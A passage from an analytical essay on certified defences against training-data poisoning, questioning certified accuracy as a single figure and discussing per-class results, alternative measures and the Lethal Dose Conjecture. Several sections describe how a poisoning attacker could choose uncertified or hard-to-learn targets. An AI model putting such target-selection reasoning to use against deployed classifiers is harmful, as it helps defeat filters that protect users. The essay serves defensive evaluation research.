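However, the guarantee depends on the assumed budget, and an operator cannot observe how much poison an attacker used. An attacker who exceeds the budget can produce a wrong prediction with a large certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point about certificates in general in *Position*, though they mostly discuss test-time ones. They conclude that an operator can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

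Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so researchers can measure it only on a test set with known labels. When a new message reaches a spam filter, the operator can compute the certified radius of the filter's prediction but does not know the message's true class.

### Comparisons between defences

The second premise holds only for a fixed budget, because the curves of two defences can cross. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* gives these results for two Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) ensembles on CIFAR-10.

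| Budget | Certified accuracy, 50 parts | Certified accuracy, 250 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.15% | 55.84% |
| 1 | 67.85% | 54.82% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |

The ensemble with 50 parts is ahead at a budget of 10 and far behind at 20. An operator has to choose an ensemble without knowing the attacker's budget.

Published comparisons can hide this choice. The same paper compares DPA with ensembles trained on random samples of the data. It reports that DPA certifies more than 46% of test images at a budget of 10 and about 34% at a budget of 20, while the other ensembles certify less than 40% and 25%. DPA's figure at 10 matches its 50-part ensemble and its figure at 20 matches its 250-part ensemble, but neither ensemble achieves both figures.

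The meaning of "certified accuracy" also varies. That paper calls the usual figure the "certified fraction" and uses "certified accuracy" for a collective bound, which is never lower. For the 50-part ensemble and a budget of 1, the certified fraction is 67.85% and the collective bound is 68.79%. Budgets may count label flips, replacements, or insertions and deletions, so equal budgets can allow very different attacks.

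A better proof can also raise certified accuracy without changing the model, as the exact method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues did for small ensembles. A ranking by certified accuracy therefore depends partly on the quality of the proofs.

### An average over targets

The third premise matters most for an attacker who chooses. Let s(x) be 1 if the system classifies input x correctly with a radius of at least the budget, and 0 otherwise. If the attacker's target is x with probability q(x), the guaranteed success rate of the defence is

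Σ q(x) · s(x), summed over all inputs x.

Certified accuracy equals this sum when every test input is equally likely to be the target. A different choice of q can give a different figure for the same defence, training set and budget.

If no input is more than w times as likely to be an attacker's target as it is to appear in the test set, the share of targets without a guarantee is at most w times the share of test inputs without one. With a certified accuracy of 90%, at most 20% of targets lack a guarantee when w is 2, but all of them can lack one when w is 10.

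*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) raises the same objection to averages for test-time certificates. Attackers may target individual inputs, and the inputs a deployed system receives may carry different risks and be distributed differently from a standard test set. The paper also shows that the average can hide which certification method is better for which inputs. One popular formula gives larger radii when two classes share almost all the votes, and another does so when the votes spread over more classes. A ranking of methods on one dataset may therefore reverse on another whose classes overlap more.

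### Ten acceptable targets

Suppose a defence certifies 90% of inputs and an attacker will accept any of ten targets, drawn independently. The chance that all ten have certificates is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is uncertified is about 65%. With 20 targets, it rises to 88%. To keep this chance at 10% with ten targets, the defence would have to certify about 99% of inputs.

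These numbers are realistic. The 50-part ensemble on CIFAR-10 classifies 70.15% of the test images correctly, and 90% of those (63.15% of the test set) are certified at a budget of three insertions or deletions. If an attacker draws ten images that the ensemble classifies correctly, there is a 65% chance that at least one is not certified at that budget. At a budget of 10, the chance is over 98%.

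The calculation assumes that the targets are independent. Ten slightly different versions of one advertisement probably have similar radii, which brings the chance closer to 10%. An attacker who writes ten very different or unusual messages might have a chance above 65%.

The attacker must also know which of the ten targets is uncertified. An attacker who cannot tell, and can aim at only one, picks an uncertified target 10% of the time. Knowing the radii therefore raises this attacker's chance from 10% to 65%.

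### Two defences with the same certified accuracy

A hypothetical test set of 1,000 messages contains 200 each of newsletters, receipts, job advertisements, personal messages and investment offers. Defence A certifies 80% of every type. Defence B certifies 95% of the first four types but only 20% of investment offers. Both leave 200 messages uncertified, so both have a certified accuracy of 80%, but 160 of B's uncertified messages are investment offers.

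| Attacker's targets | Guaranteed by A | Guaranteed by B |
|---|---|---|
| A random message of any type | 80% | 80% |
| An investment offer half the time, otherwise another type | 80% | 57.5% |
| Always an investment offer | 80% | 20% |
| Never an investment offer | 80% | 95% |

Neither defence is better against every attacker. If fraudsters are the main threat, A is safer. Certified accuracy for each type of target is enough to calculate the guarantee for any mixture of types, as long as the attacker picks targets at random within a type. The lowest of these accuracies is the guarantee against an attacker who knows which type is weakest.

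### Published figures by class

No published evaluation of a poisoning certificate appears to break certified accuracy down by class or subgroup, although researchers already have the radii and labels needed to do so.

Attacks on undefended models give some reason to expect differences. Xu and colleagues found cats and dogs easy to attack. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports an attack that lowered the accuracy of a model trained on census data from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women who were high school graduates. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes poisoning that makes a model less fair to one group while maintaining its overall performance.

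For test-time certificates, *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang et al., 2025) reports certified accuracy across all classes and for the worst class. The results in the table are for standard models, before any attempt to improve accuracy on the weak classes. The radius is the size of the permitted change to the image.

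| Dataset | Radius | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 71.4% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 58.6% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 | 64.8% | 26% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.05 | 48.6% | 12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.15 | 37.2% | 2% |

The worst class in Tiny-ImageNet is already much less accurate than the dataset as a whole at a radius of 0, so part of the difference is unrelated to certificates. But the worst class also loses a larger share of its accuracy as the radius grows. At 0.15, it keeps 8% of its original accuracy, compared with 57% for the whole dataset.

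Jin and colleagues also provide a real counterpart to defences A and B. They briefly retrained a CIFAR-10 model with a penalty on concentrated errors. At one noise level and a radius of 0.25, overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%, while certified accuracy on the worst class rose from 32% to 42%.

The worst-class figures are imprecise because each rests on only 50 images. The 2% for Tiny-ImageNet represents a single image, and the 26% for CIFAR-10 is compatible with a true value between about 16% and 40%. Two other papers support the general pattern. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that, with the same kind of certificate, certified error was high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that ordinary accuracy became more unequal between classes as researchers added more noise to obtain larger radii.

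It is unclear whether poisoning certificates follow this pattern, because a DPA radius reflects how well classifiers trained on separate data agree, while a test-time radius reflects how close an input is to the boundary between classes. Hard classes probably do badly on both.

An operator who wants to check subgroups needs enough examples of each. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on statistical tests of fairness, planted the same gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 examples and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting subgroup sizes and confidence intervals, and treating a small group without a detected gap as unresolved. The same advice suits certified accuracy. If a test set contains only six messages of some type, certificates for all six are weak evidence about the next hundred.

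### Alternative measures

Several other measures could supplement certified accuracy or replace it.

| Measure | What it needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of all certified radii | Vote counts and true labels | Which inputs attackers want |
| Certified accuracy weighted by harm | An estimate of the harm of each error | How uncertain the estimates are |
| Smallest radius among critical inputs | A list of these inputs in advance | Every input not on the list |
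| Share still answered under attack | An answer threshold | The cost and quality of the fallback |
| Collective bound | A fixed set of inputs and much more computation | Which predictions change |

The distribution of radii is the easiest of these to report. A full curve of certified accuracy already shows it for correct predictions, so the operator only has to add the radii of wrong ones. The distribution also shows when a single figure is enough. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, Levine and Feizi classified 95.5% of the images correctly and certified all of those predictions against 5,952 label flips, out of 13,007 training labels. With up to that many flips, an attacker gains nothing by choosing among the correctly classified test images.

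Replacing the distribution with its average would be a mistake. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show this for test-time certificates based on votes over noisy copies of an input, in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. With two equally common classes and enough noisy copies, a model that always gives the same answer gets a higher average radius than a model that is right on 90% of the copies of every input. Small gains on easy inputs can also raise the average disproportionately. Raising the share of correct votes on an input from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. They found that methods that improved the average had made models worse on hard inputs, and that seven papers at leading conferences had claimed the best results based on the average alone.

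In a partition ensemble, the radius grows in proportion to the vote gap, so easy inputs don't get this extreme weight. But the average can still be misleading. If misclassified images count as zero, the average radius equals the sum of certified accuracy over all budgets from 1 upwards. Based on the published figures, the average is at most 10.7 for the 50-part CIFAR-10 ensemble and at least 13.6 for the 250-part one. It therefore favours the 250-part ensemble, even though that ensemble gets 44% of the images wrong without any attack, compared with 30% for the 50-part one.

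Weighting test inputs by harm can greatly change certified accuracy. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 test messages would each cause one unit of harm if misclassified, and the other ten would each cause 1,000. If only those ten are uncertified, certified accuracy is 99%, but the harm-weighted figure is 9%. The weights should ideally also reflect how likely each input is to be a target, because the errors that most harm the operator may not be the ones an attacker most wants. Both the harms and the likelihoods are guesses, and an operator can choose them to make a defence look good.

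**The smallest radius among critical inputs** involves no averaging. For P, Q and R from the 50-classifier example, it is 2. This measure suits operators who can list what they must protect. It is a poor basis for comparing systems, because adding an input to the list can only lower the figure, and a single odd input with a radius of 0 makes the figure 0. It also covers only the exact inputs on the list, so a reworded message may have a different radius.

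The share of inputs still answered under attack requires no new computation for a DPA ensemble. It equals certified accuracy at a budget of t + b, where t is the answer threshold and b is the attacker's budget. This follows from the earlier result on the budget needed to force an abstention. For the 50-part ensemble with both values at 5, the guaranteed share is 46.44%, while certified accuracy at a budget of 5 is 58.07%. The second figure does not account for forced abstentions. The share still answered should appear with the false-abstention rate.

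**Collective bounds** limit the total damage of one attack, but add nothing against an attacker with a single target.

For most operators, the best starting point is probably the full curve for each type of input, with the number of test examples. Operators already have the data for it and can calculate most of the other measures from it. Only the operator of a particular system can decide how to weight harms and which inputs are critical, so researchers could hardly include either in a general comparison.

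### Replies in defence of the single figure

One reply is that attackers often cannot choose a weak target. They must poison the data before training, when the final votes do not exist yet, and many have a fixed aim from the start. A company that wants one advertisement to pass a spam filter, for example, did not write it because its radius is small. An average is the right kind of measure for such attackers, but it should be taken over the targets attackers want, and a spam filter's test set contains mostly messages that no attacker would try to get through. The reply therefore supports certified accuracy on a test set of plausible targets. It fails for attackers who can rewrite their message until its radius is small.

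A second reply is that weak inputs are hard to find. In the example with ten targets, an attacker who doesn't know which inputs are weak does no better than certified accuracy implies. But attackers may learn this from an earlier version of the system or from their own copy. An operator who relies on secrecy, as Cullen and colleagues recommend, also gives up part of a certificate's appeal, which is that it holds even if the attacker knows everything.

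A third reply is that certified accuracy is too pessimistic, because many uncertified inputs are safe. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that Finite Aggregation with 1,200 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% on MNIST when 1% of the training data is poisoned, yet the best known attack on overall accuracy, using 3% poison, only lowers an undefended network from over 99% to around 90%. The 0% is largely due to the number of parts, since 1% is 600 examples and no ensemble with 1,200 parts can certify a radius above 600. The attack also tries to cause as many errors as possible, so it shows little about what the same amount of poison could do to one chosen image.

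The reply is correct that certified accuracy does not predict how often attacks succeed. But an operator who needs a guarantee cannot rely on robustness beyond what the certificate proves. That extra robustness may be large for some inputs and absent for others, and an attacker who can choose the target will look for inputs that lack it.

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues consider a more general defence, that any certificate improves security even if that security is incomplete. They accept this, but think the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They also reject the excuse that the field is still writing for specialists, since non-specialists who adopt these systems later will misread the same claims. They recommend tests that resemble real uses and explanations of what a given radius means for the data in question. They do not ask researchers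 to stop reporting certified accuracy, and the objections above do not require that either. A figure reported with its budget and the source of its test inputs is true and useful, but it should not be read as showing that each input is protected.

### Inputs that no defence may be able to certify

Even a perfect defence might leave some inputs uncertified. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, since it proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any defence can tolerate. In its exact form, the conjecture applies to single inputs, not averages.

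Take an input x with most likely label y. Let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which some learner predicts y with at least a fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can insert and delete about N/n examples on average to reduce the probability that any learner with N training examples predicts y to 1/K, the chance of guessing correctly at random among K classes. The N/n estimate holds up to a constant factor that does not depend on N or n.

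Wang and colleagues proved this for a task in which learners can only memorise. The m possible inputs are equally common, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. A learner needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input x. An attacker targeting x can pick one of the K labels at random and swap it with the true label on every copy of x in the training data. The proof considers only learners that treat all labels alike, so swapping two labels in the data also swaps the learner's chances of predicting them. Averaged over the attacker's random choice, the learner labels x correctly with probability 1/K.

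With 50,000 training examples and 1,000 possible inputs, x appears about 50 times. The attacker changes the labels of 45 of these copies on average, because with ten classes the random label is the true one a tenth of the time. That amounts to 90 insertions and deletions, and no voting rule or training method of this kind can resist it.

A more general argument compares two possible worlds in which x has different correct labels. Suppose a single training example differs between the two worlds with probability δ (formally, the total variation distance between the two distributions). A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by replacing a share δ of it. If δ is 0.1%, the learner needs roughly 1,000 examples, and the attacker can remove all evidence of which world the data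 came from by replacing about 50 of 50,000.

If the conjecture holds, certified accuracy has a ceiling that depends on the task. Suppose that one input takes 50 examples to learn and another takes 5,000. With 50,000 training examples, the tolerable budgets are on the order of 1,000 and 10. At a budget of 100, some defence might certify the first input, but probably none could certify the second. Inputs that are hard to learn would therefore be good targets for an attacker, whichever defence the operator uses. However, nobody can yet calculate how many examples it takes to learn a real photograph or message, so the conjecture does not identify these inputs in practice.

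The conjecture also affects what an operator should do about a low certified accuracy. The inputs that don't count towards it include some that the system misclassifies, some that are safe but lack a proof, some that a better defence could protect, and perhaps some that no defence could protect with the same data. A tighter proof helps only the second group, and a better voting rule helps mainly the third. For the last group, the operator needs more clean examples of that kind of input, a learner that needs fewer of them, or a fallback that does not depend on the training data. In the memorisation task, doubling the number of clean copies of x doubles the number the attacker has to relabel.
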